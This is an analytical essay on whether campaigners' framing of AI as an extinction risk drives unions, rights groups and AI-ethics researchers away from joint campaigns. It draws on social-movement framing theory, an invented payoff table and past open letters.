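# Extinction-risk framing and its effect on coalitions with labour, harms and rights groups

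## The dispute, the groups in it and what would count as evidence

Extinction-risk framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly as a threat to human survival or to human control of the future. The campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI both use this framing. Many other organisations want limits on the same companies for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Unions fear for jobs, civil-rights groups object to biased hiring software, and child-safety groups want to keep certain chatbots away from children. These organisations mostly use present-harm framing, which presents AI chiefly as a source of current or near-term harms, such as job loss, bias, surveillance or harm to children.

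The two camps would probably have more political influence together than apart. AI campaigners disagree about whether the extinction message keeps the camps from working together. Some think it drives unions and rights groups away. Others think that organisations with different fears can back the same law despite the friction between them. In the study of social movements, a frame is an account of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done, and a frame dispute is a disagreement within a movement over which frame to use.

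The dispute matters more now that the extinction message has a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take seriously the existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its future). Advocates have since turned to social video. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Popular videos can reach union members who might never see a briefing for officials.

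### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence. Its signatories say that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center recruited the signatories to show that experts were worried. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023),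 it described them as a historic coalition of AI experts, joined by philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars, economists and scientists who study pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. The description does not mention trade unionists or civil-rights leaders.

The Center explained the purpose of its statement more than its choice of the word "extinction". In the preamble, it wrote that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement was meant to overcome this. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech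 world warns risk of extinction from AI*. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the topic further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas considered acceptable in political discussion. A milder word than "extinction" would not have weakened the taboo.

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was short because the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The statement therefore sets out a priority but makes no policy demand. A union official could have endorsed that priority but would have found no bill in the statement to support.

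The same day, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in an interview for Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker argued that hypothetical dangers distract the public and regulators from concrete ones, such as exploited labour and stolen data. Hendrycks answered that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

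A week later the Center went further and, in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. One proposal would make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, which the Center noted would cover everything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. This is frame bridging, which means linking two groups' separate frames so that each group recognises its own concern in the joint message. The Center also wrote that it hoped to build a broad coalition. Its one-sentence statement reached far more people than the newsletter did, and any potential partner who saw only the headlines would have missed the offer.

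### The possible partners

A coalition partner is an organisation that works with others on a shared demand while keeping its own aims, members and leaders. Six kinds of organisation come up most often as possible partners for extinction-risk campaigners.

**Unions** want a say in how employers use AI. In a survey of 1,200 workers by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, 95% wanted people rather than AI to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them (Hsu, 2026, *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*). The federation is pressing for laws along those lines. Its technology institute has also joined a series of policy briefs that includes the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* and an earlier brief on unemployment insurance. Congress has started to consider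 AI-related job losses too. A Senate bill of October 2026 would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to CBS News (*As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

Unions disagree with each other, though. National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants support a bill to pause data centre construction, while the building trades oppose any pause, as Truthout reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to lobby against a moratorium, because its members wire the buildings.

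**Civil-liberties and anti-discrimination groups** want limits on surveillance and on automated decisions that deny people jobs or services because of race or sex. Many already have allies. In California, the advocacy organisation TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights, economic justice, consumer protection and privacy groups, according to Bracy in *The Critics are Right*. An extinction-risk campaigner who approaches one of these groups is therefore often dealing with an existing coalition that has its own agenda.

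**Child-safety groups** focus on companion chatbots and AI-generated sexual images of children. They already have a substantial legislative record. California has passed a law on companion chatbots, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a federal bill to ban the chatbots for minors.

**Creators** (writers, actors, musicians and artists) want to control how their work and likeness are used, and to be paid for that use. They have pursued this through copyright law and contracts, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI clauses.

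**Faith groups** have a more general demand. For example, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI.

**AI ethics researchers** study bias, labour conditions and corporate power in the AI industry. DAIR wants regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The AI Now Institute wants humans to be able to override a system's decision. The group has few members to mobilise, but journalists and legislators consult them, so their objections have more reach than the group's size would suggest.

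The groups do not divide as neatly as this list suggests. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, argued in September 2026 that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. One leader's speech does not establish what other unions think, but it does show that workers' organisations do not all reject the extinction message.

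### The alienation claim and the wide-tent claim

Alienation, in this dispute, means that a partner declines to join, lowers its effort, objects in public or leaves because of how campaigners present the cause. The argument that extinction-risk framing has this effect runs in four steps:

1. Warnings of extinction take up the attention of journalists, legislators and funders.
2. Potential partners read this as a ranking that puts their own concern below another.
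3. They lower their cooperation with the people who issue the warnings.
4. The coalition is weaker for it.

Baker's complaint about distraction concerns the first step in the argument. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk lowers concern for, or action on, AI's immediate harms. The rest of the argument could hold even if this claim is false, because a civil-rights group might feel slighted by the extinction message even in a year when bias got more press than ever. Distraction could also occur without alienating anyone, if the groups that lost attention blamed newspapers.

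The ranking is mostly an inference. The 2023 sentence compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention jobs or bias. Some campaigners do openly rank extinction risk first, however, as Krueger does in the title of his 2026 essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. "An overriding priority" is a stronger claim than "a global priority alongside" others, and a coalition partner could reasonably resent it without minding the weaker one.

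A wide tent is a coalition whose members share some demands but need not share the reasons for them. Its supporters can accept that the extinction message takes attention from other issues, and even that partners feel outranked. They deny that partners then cooperate less, or that the coalition ends up weaker when some do.

The case for continued cooperation is that organisations join a coalition because they support its demand. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that his group welcomes people with all kinds of worries about AI so long as they accept its proposed solutions. Bracy takes a compatible view from the left, arguing that it makes no political difference whether human-level AI is close, because AI is already reshaping society. But this case depends on the groups having a demand in common. Nurses who want control over staffing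 software, for example, would not get it from a pause on frontier AI, and regulating that software would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

The other defence is that an alarming message might lose a coalition some partners but gain it others. ControlAI's team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder who is otherwise critical of leading with extinction. Whether that support makes up for the absence of a union federation depends on the law the coalition is trying to pass.

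Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that partners would join a popular AI safety movement and the extinction message would get lost. People sometimes confuse this with the fear of alienating partners. Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would have to draw on worries about jobs, the environment and corporate power, and that those causes would then capture it. He would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First disagrees. He told Transformer, for *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the legislation will leave out safety advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics.

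Leicht's worry applies most strongly to a conflationary alliance, one held together by a word or slogan that its members understand in different ways. "AI safety" is an obvious candidate. A parent may take it to mean a chatbot that does not encourage self-harm, while a ControlAI campaigner may take it to mean a system that cannot escape human control. Both can campaign for "AI safety" together until a legislator asks which of the two a bill should cover. A wide tent is less vulnerable to this problem because its members know that they disagree about reasons and have agreed on a demand anyway.

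### Feelings, statements and conduct

People arguing about the extinction message tend to treat three outcomes as one: what the public feels, what partner organisations say, and what those organisations do over time. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Surveys and experiments measure what the public feels, and the extinction message has done badly on one such measure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British trial in which extinction scored 14 out of 100 on an index of willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), likewise argue that talk of catastrophe is a poor way to mobilise the public. But a message can fail to mobilise people without alienating an ally. A union may decide that extinction is a hopeless subject for a members' meeting and still co-sign a bill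 on testing AI models. A slogan can also draw a large crowd to a protest but lose the support of an organisation.

The same essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, so the comparison is poor evidence even about mobilising. It also doesn't show whether any union or rights group stayed away because of the word "extinction".

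Organisations' statements are easier to find, in interviews, speeches and open letters such as the one that unions and civil-society groups sent to the British government in 2023. An open letter of complaint counts as mild alienation under the definition above, but an organisation may complain to change a coalition's priorities and then stay in it. Friendly statements are no more reliable as evidence, since a speech commits a union to very little.

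What groups do over time is the best evidence and the hardest to collect. It includes signing on, lending staff, spending money and still taking part two years later. The type of coalition matters too. An event coalition forms for a single bill, letter or protest, while an enduring coalition is meant to last across campaigns. In November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, joined two other nonprofits in suing five AI companies to stop them from developing new models. The complaint describes products that "could kill us all", as Scripps News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*. This is an event coalition, but a lawsuit takes more commitment than a signature, so it is good evidence that two established groups outside the extinction-risk camp will act on the extinction message at least once.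 The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and standing programmes on policy and messaging, is meant to be an enduring coalition, but its membership list doesn't yet show whether it will last.

Even good records of what groups did may not show why they did it. The electrical workers' union would oppose a data-centre moratorium however it was framed, because its members would lose work, so its absence is not evidence that extinction-risk framing alienated it. Groups may also object to the people behind a campaign. Baker objected to the 2023 statement partly as self-serving, and the signatures of three AI chief executives made that charge easy to make. Other potential partners distrust effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good and that funded much early work on AI safety. Transformer quotes a former Biden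 administration official as saying that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". A group that holds this view might refuse to campaign with the same people even on hiring bias.

In the cleanest test, the same campaigners would invite comparable organisations to support the same demand, citing extinction risk in some invitations and present harms in others, and then track which ones joined and which stayed. Without such a test, most of the evidence comes from published lists of signatories, which leave out organisations that declined or never heard of the campaign.

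## What theories of framing and coalitions predict

Without such a test, much of the argument about the extinction message rests on theory. Sociologists who study social movements make most of the case that the message drives partners away. The case for a broad coalition starts with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who worry that a broad coalition would draw attention away from extinction risk have made their case mostly on blogs and forums.

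### Why a frame might drive a partner away

Frame alignment is the fit between what a person cares about and what a movement organisation stands for. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) introduced the idea and argued that people do not take part in a movement without it, even when they have a grievance. A nurse may hate the software that sets her shifts and still see no reason to attend a PauseAI rally, because what is said there about superintelligence has nothing to do with that software.

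Campaigners can try to close the gap. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe four ways of doing so. For an extinction-risk campaigner who wants a union's support, they might look like this:

- Bridging links the two frames, as the Center for AI Safety tried to do by backing AI Now's liability proposal.
- Amplification dwells on a value that members already hold, such as the belief that people should make the decisions about people.
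- Extension adds the union's own issue, say staffing levels, to the campaign's platform.
- Transformation tries to change how members understand the problem, so that they come to see layoffs as an early sign of humans losing control.

A campaigner who takes the extinction message to a union unaltered is attempting transformation, which asks the most of the partner.

Benford and Snow use "resonance" for a frame's power to move its audience, and they trace it to credibility and salience. Credibility depends on whether campaigners act in line with what they say, whether they can point to evidence and whether the audience trusts the speaker. Salience depends on how central the frame's values are to people's lives, how well it matches their daily experience and whether it fits the stories their culture already tells. The extinction message meets only some of these criteria with a union audience.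 Few values are more central than survival, and stories of machines turning on their makers are older than computers. Geoffrey Hinton is a credible speaker, but Sam Altman is less so because he warns about a technology his own company is building. The message is weakest on daily experience, since members have encountered scheduling software but not superintelligence.

Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, tested part of this on protesters. Frames resonated more when they appealed to everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant. They also resonated more when they blamed a specific person or organisation rather than a general actor or an intangible cause. The finding on blame is somewhat encouraging for extinction-risk campaigners, who can name OpenAI as easily as a union can. But Ketelaars studied people who had already joined a protest, and testing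 whether a frame alienates people requires studying those who stayed at home.

People may also reject a frame because of who used it before. Benford and Snow report that many Czech women in the 1990s turned away from feminism, partly because an unpopular communist state had imposed paid work on them. A union that distrusts AI companies could likewise reject the extinction-risk frame because those companies' chief executives signed the 2023 statement.

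According to Benford and Snow, the Czech study is one of the few to examine a framing that failed. This scarcity is a serious weakness if the literature is to be used to predict failure. Benford and Snow also introduce most of their claims about resonance with the word "hypothetically", and Benford (1997) had already complained that the field was short of systematic empirical studies. The theory is an imperfect match for coalitions of organisations, because Snow and colleagues set out to explain why individuals join movements. A union's officers can sign a joint letter for reasons most members never hear about, or refuse one that most members would like.

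Extinction-risk framing could also alienate these groups by competing with their issues for time. A committee chair has a limited number of hearing days, even if people's capacity for worry is not limited (psychologists have tested that separately). In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want debate to move from superintelligence to accountability, though they write that they take long-term risks seriously. So an organisation can accept that a danger may be real and still resent the time it takes up.

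Competition for money is harder to establish. Benford and Snow cite research on the American civil rights movement in which the "rights" frame beat its rivals because of who controlled the funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed, not because of its cultural resonance. This history gives rights groups grounds for concern when very rich donors favour one account of what is wrong with AI. But those donations may not reduce the groups' own funding. Someone who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research, and an anti-bias project loses out only if both causes were asking the same funder.

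Potential partners can also feel insulted, because some AI safety advocates describe other groups' worries about AI as a force multiplier for policies the advocates already want. A union official who hears this can infer that the campaigners will stop talking about her members' jobs once the subject stops being useful. The AlgorithmWatch paper gives a related reason for suspicion. It defines longtermism, a philosophy with many adherents in AI safety, as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, so that the probability of extinction counts for more than a present improvement such as building a hospital. Even if campaigners who believe this are pleasant to work with, their partners can infer that the campaigners rank present concerns below extinction risk.

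Coalition partners routinely use each other. A union, for example, wants votes that it can't win by itself. It becomes wrong when one side treats the other's aim as having no weight of its own. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay in favour of coalitions whose members' reasons only partly overlap, urges safety campaigners to treat partners as equals. This advice concerns conduct, such as who drafts the platform and who speaks at the press conference, so a campaign could drop the word "extinction" altogether and still ignore it.

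### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) suggests that coalition partners may not need to share a frame, or even put up with one. It describes how people in legal disputes settle on an outcome, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Two judges might order a company to reinstate a worker, one out of concern for equality and the other out of respect for contracts, and in their joint opinion they need only state that the company broke its own dismissal procedure.

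Sunstein considers such agreements a source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. That respect matters for the problem of insult, because a campaigner who asks a union to support a clause without questioning the union's reasons treats those reasons as the union's own business. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extends the idea of such agreements from courts to democratic discussion.

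*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) examines the alleged gulf between AI researchers who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones, including the fear that the two camps compete for a fixed amount of attention. It proposes an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the camps cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate outlooks, and identifies four candidate policy areas. For example, a person who fears biased hiring software and a person who fears losing control of a superintelligence could both support a law that lets independent auditors inspect a company's models.

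Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement may be brittle, may be only a stopgap, and may settle on principles too vague to guide anyone. For a coalition trying to pass a bill, vagueness is the most important of these limits. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreement on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. Agreement on abstractions helps people who disagree to write a constitution, but a bill requires agreement on particulars.

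Sunstein's model is harder to apply to campaigns than it looks, for two reasons. A union can leave a coalition, whereas judges have to decide the case in front of them. A campaign also has to give the public reasons for its proposals. Nurses may back an audit clause for their own purposes and then see on television that "their" bill is about preventing the end of humanity. They and their allies still agree on the clause, but the framing is straining the coalition again.

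Benford and Snow also cite some research suggesting that a movement's account of a problem narrows the solutions its members find reasonable. A group that blames employers' power would naturally seek bargaining rights, while a group worried about a system nobody can control would naturally want to stop building it. Even groups that share a goal can disagree about the cause of the problem, as nuclear disarmament groups did when they quarrelled bitterly over whom or what to blame. Groups with different diagnoses can still support the same rule, but they will agree on fewer rules than a list of their complaints about AI would suggest.

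The same review also includes encouraging examples. In the late 1980s, West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund successfully linked their frame to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied them, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, as long as people find the connection between the problems plausible. In Chile, the left's frame of the 1950s and 1960s dealt only with working-class issues and had no room for feminism, whereas the call for a "return to democracy" in the 1980s did have room for it. Human control over AI is a much broader frame than extinction, since it covers both a nurse overruling a staffing program and a government halting a training run, so it might reach more groups in the same way.

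In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argue that the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" is holding AI governance back and that work on shared policy interests could change that. They think the two camps already have enough common ground to work with.

Partners can also share an event without sharing a message. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, announced a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a new group that focuses on current harms. He kept the two brands distinct by giving PauseAI UK a separate sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development. This limits how much each side must compromise on framing. It also requires less agreement than Sunstein's arrangement, because the groups need to agree only on a date and a place, not on a rule. Miller also said that most people he knows in AI safety favour big-tent protests in theory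 but develop misgivings when they meet the partners.

### The worry that breadth dilutes the message

The term "conflationary alliance" comes from *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023). Over about ten years, Andrew Critch asked roughly thirty people what they meant by "consciousness". He recalls seventeen different answers, including introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, and being awake. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised by them. Yet nearly all of them valued whatever they meant by the word, so they could readily agree that consciousness matters.

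Critch infers that an alliance of this kind grows because of confusion over what its shared word means. The more meanings the word has, the more people will rally to it. The alliance then resists defining the word precisely, since that would split it into factions. Nobody has to plan this, because groups that avoid defining the word tend to last longer than those that do.

The evidence is thin because Critch interviewed mostly academics, took few notes and reported from memory years later. One reader marked the post down for a misleading method. Critch lists "safety" and "alignment" among other words that might be conflated but declines to argue the point. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* claims that factions with smaller concerns than extinction have already co-opted the name "AI safety". Some advocates tried to avoid this confusion by rebranding. A commenter on *AI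 Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a 2025 post, fondly recalls "AINotKillEveryoneism" as a name that put the core issue at the centre. That name is hard to misunderstand, but it bluntly states the message that is supposed to drive partners away, so using it to avoid vagueness would alienate them further.

Critch describes an easier remedy in the introduction to his series *Conflationary Alliances*. He tries to join such an alliance only when he is willing to say openly that its members mean different things by the word, and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously. An alliance that stays together after hearing this is well on its way to being a wide tent.

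Leicht argues against a popular AI safety movement because he thinks supporters commit themselves to specific demands, judge success by them, and feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology does. A movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a fixed threshold of computing power for training, would by now be defending an unworkable policy. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expects supporters to drift towards causes where they can see progress, and politicians to satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with rules that do little for safety.

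Benford and Snow cite a study of a similar drift in the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886. According to the study, ordinary supporters widened the movement's frame, its leaders disliked the result, and the movement became unstable.

But Leicht's own evidence supports coalitions more than his conclusion does. He credits public opposition with defeating a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down. That opposition reached Congress through Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, populist conservatives who did not owe their influence to AI safety groups. He concludes that the opposition carried weight because it looked genuine, and that a movement built with safety donors' money would make such support look bought. Yet in that vote, people with other motives also delivered a result that safety advocates wanted. One of the narrow organisations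 Leicht prefers is Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Groups like that are natural members of an event coalition. His objection is a serious one to a single mass movement under the name "AI safety", but it has little force against a joint campaign for a bill.

A stricter objection, raised in online debate among AI safety advocates, is that a broad coalition becomes useful only once campaigners have a policy that would substantially reduce the danger and needs only more supporters to pass. On this view, no such policy exists yet. The measures that would help are drastic, such as a ban on private individuals owning more than eight GPUs (the chips used to train AI) or a negotiated international pause that includes China. Politicians will not consider these until they understand what the companies are trying to build, so the main job for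 now is to explain that. Talking about present harms makes this harder, the argument goes, because listeners return to picturing a better chatbot.

The force of this objection depends on whether modest policies are worth having. If testing rules and legal liability lower the risk even somewhat, the groups already have something to form a coalition around. But if only a pause would help, a safety campaigner who works for a year on an audit bill has wasted that year. The campaigner would also be a poor partner for a union, because they would privately think the bill was pointless.

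Advocates of a shared battle reply that both camps face the same opponent, a few companies that make decisions affecting everyone with little oversight. They argue that this arrangement is the source of the harm whether AI turns out to be a crude text generator or a superintelligence. Both camps should therefore want to slow the research, reduce the hype and increase public scrutiny, and both can use competition law, liability, copyright suits and controls on computing power. The groups need not merge, because each can continue its own work and cooperate where their goals overlap.

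The reply is stronger against the claim that the camps have nothing in common than on how much they should demand together. If superintelligence is a fantasy, AI's harms are smaller and its benefits may outweigh them, so a person worried about bias could sensibly prefer targeted rules to a halt in research. The two camps may also both support "evaluations" but want to test for entirely different things. They could ask for both kinds, though this would make the bill longer. "The problem is corporate power" is itself a frame, which many AI ethics researchers already use and some extinction-risk campaigners would have to learn.

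PauseAI US, which accepts supporters whatever their reasons, avoids that difficulty by fixing the demand in advance. This protects the extinction concern from dilution, because newcomers can't vote to drop the pause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement has a similar shared demand. Its factions disagree about a great deal, but all want to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether AI groups could ever agree on an equivalent. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, doubted it, citing the dispute over data centres' water use as an example of how differently the sides see the facts. Fixing the demand also excludes everyone who can't accept it, however much they dislike the companies.

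### An illustrative calculation

This invented example shows how alienation and dilution can both arise in the same negotiation. An extinction-focused group has a bill with a 30% chance of passing without a union's support and a 45% chance with it.

The union wants its own clause in the bill and values that clause at 100. Coordinating with the group costs it 10, and it could expect 25 by campaigning alone. It may also pay a framing cost, *f*, in angry members or a damaged reputation, for appearing beside the group's message. It joins if

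0.45 × 100 − 10 − *f* ≥ 25,

which means that *f* can be at most 10.

The extinction-focused group values its original bill at 100, so campaigning alone is worth 0.30 × 100 = 30 to it. Coordination costs it 5. Adding the union's clause, and perhaps dropping something to make room, changes the bill's value to *V*. The group accepts the revised bill if

0.45 × *V* − 5 ≥ 30,

which requires *V* to be about 78 or more. Four cases follow.

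| Joint framing | *f* | *V* | Union's payoff (needs 25) | Group's payoff (needs 30) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, members mostly indifferent | 6 | 90 | 29 | 35.5 | Both join |
| Extinction, members hostile | 15 | 90 | 20 | 35.5 | Union stays out |
| Present harms, bill lightly revised | 2 | 85 | 33 | 33.3 | Both join |
| Present harms, bill heavily revised | 2 | 70 | 33 | 26.5 | Group stays out |

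If the union's members are hostile to the extinction message, a campaign that uses it will lose the union's support. If a present-harm campaign would also mean revising the bill so heavily that the extinction-focused group no longer wants it, neither framing works.

The group can sometimes save a failing deal by paying the union. With hostile members and *V* at 90, the union falls 5 short of what it needs and the group has 5.5 to spare. If both sides' values are in the same currency, the group could pay 5 of the union's coordination costs, perhaps by funding a staff member, which would give the union just enough reason to join.

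In other cases framing makes no difference. A union that could expect 36 from campaigning alone would refuse to join even if *f* were zero, because the joint campaign would bring it only 35. As with the electrical workers, its absence would not be evidence that the framing had alienated it.

How much the union improves the bill's chances matters as much as either side's feelings. If the union raised the probability of passage only to 0.35, it could accept no loss from the framing, and the group could accept no reduction in the bill's value. If the union raised the probability to 0.60, it would accept a loss of up to 25 from the framing, and the group would accept a bill worth as little as 58.

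## What unions, rights groups and AI ethics researchers have objected to

The union in that example is worse off for appearing beside the extinction message. Real unions, rights groups and researchers have stated their objections in open letters, press statements and position papers, usually raising several at once. A campaign can address some of these objections by changing its message, but others only by changing who runs it.

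### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called the event "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The signatories included the AFL-CIO, the International Trade Union Confederation, Amnesty International, Privacy International and the AI Now Institute.

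They made three complaints:

- The summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", and the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited".
- The companies that build the most advanced systems were helping to write the rules for them.
- The agenda dwelt on "remote 'existential risks'" while algorithms were already getting people fired, profiling them unfairly for loans and guiding discredited predictive policing.

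A change of framing alone would have resolved only the third complaint. If Sunak had spent both days on hiring software but kept his guest list, the other two would have stood. Keeping the agenda but giving unions and rights groups a large share of the seats would have met the first complaint and weakened the second. The signatories did not dismiss future risks. They wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

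Their separate comments emphasised different complaints. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful" and did not mention extinction. Kate Bell of the TUC also focused on who was included, saying that it shouldn't just be "tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, criticised the hold of "narrow interests" on AI policy. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group came closest to criticising the extinction-risk framing itself, saying that the focus on "future, apocalyptic risks" belied the fact that public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias.

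Amnesty International went further than the joint letter. On the day the summit opened, Damini Satija, the head of its Algorithmic Accountability Lab, said that governments should not let "speculation about the 'existential threats'" lead them, and that the summit's commitments must not rest on "alarmist narratives". She objected that a week earlier Sunak had promoted AI as a way to catch benefit cheats, although Amnesty had shown in 2021 that a Dutch system for detecting child-benefit fraud was discriminatory, and a British trial had unfairly targeted disabled people. In her account, the government was warning about one danger from AI while spreading another. PauseAI could use the same extinction message without being open to that charge, because it does not administer benefits.

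The letter is weaker evidence of alienation than its list of signatories suggests, because it was sent to a government about a government event. No campaign group had asked these unions to join a coalition, so none of them had refused.

### The reply to the pause letter

Four AI ethics researchers had attacked the message more directly that spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, replied within days in a statement that DAIR (2023) published.

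They agreed with some of the institute's proposals. Their own paper had already called for watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such proposals, and that the letter ignored worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

Part of the four researchers' objection was that when campaigners warn of "powerful digital minds", people come to see the software as the agent, and the company that built it escapes responsibility. Naming the company responsible, which Ketelaars found also helps a frame resonate, would partly meet this objection, but adding a paragraph about bias to the letter would not have done so.

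The researchers agreed with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either. They wanted a say for migrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing material out of AI systems' output.

This is the closest thing in the 2023 record to a potential partner rejecting a campaign because of its framing, since the two sides shared at least one demand. It is not a clear case, because the researchers distrusted the Future of Life Institute, which they called longtermist, and doubted its main demand. Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The researchers could not support watermarking alone by signing the letter,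 so their reply does not show whether they would have done so alongside people who feared extinction.

### Objections to the ranking

In AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper, Loi and colleagues raise a more philosophical objection. They reject the arithmetic that some longtermists use to rank extinction above present harms. In that arithmetic, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by a practically infinite number of future people, outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They conclude that near-term and long-term concerns are compatible in themselves, but that the longtermist method "is designed to override the other". They consider genuine dialogue impossible while that method dominates.

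The kind of agreement on a rule that Sunstein describes requires much less than genuine dialogue about moral philosophy. Extinction-risk campaigners also don't need arithmetic about future people to make their case. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone now alive has reason enough to want it stopped, whatever they believe about people born in a million years.

Loi and colleagues also complain that estimates of the risk are falsely precise. Nobody can observe how often superintelligences destroy civilisations, so the probabilities come from expert opinion. The researchers also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human-rights abuses might erode democracy, which might stop countries from cooperating, which might leave them unable to handle an existential threat. Loi and colleagues mean this example as a criticism, but a campaigner could use it for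 frame bridging, since it makes a rights group's ordinary work part of preventing catastrophe.

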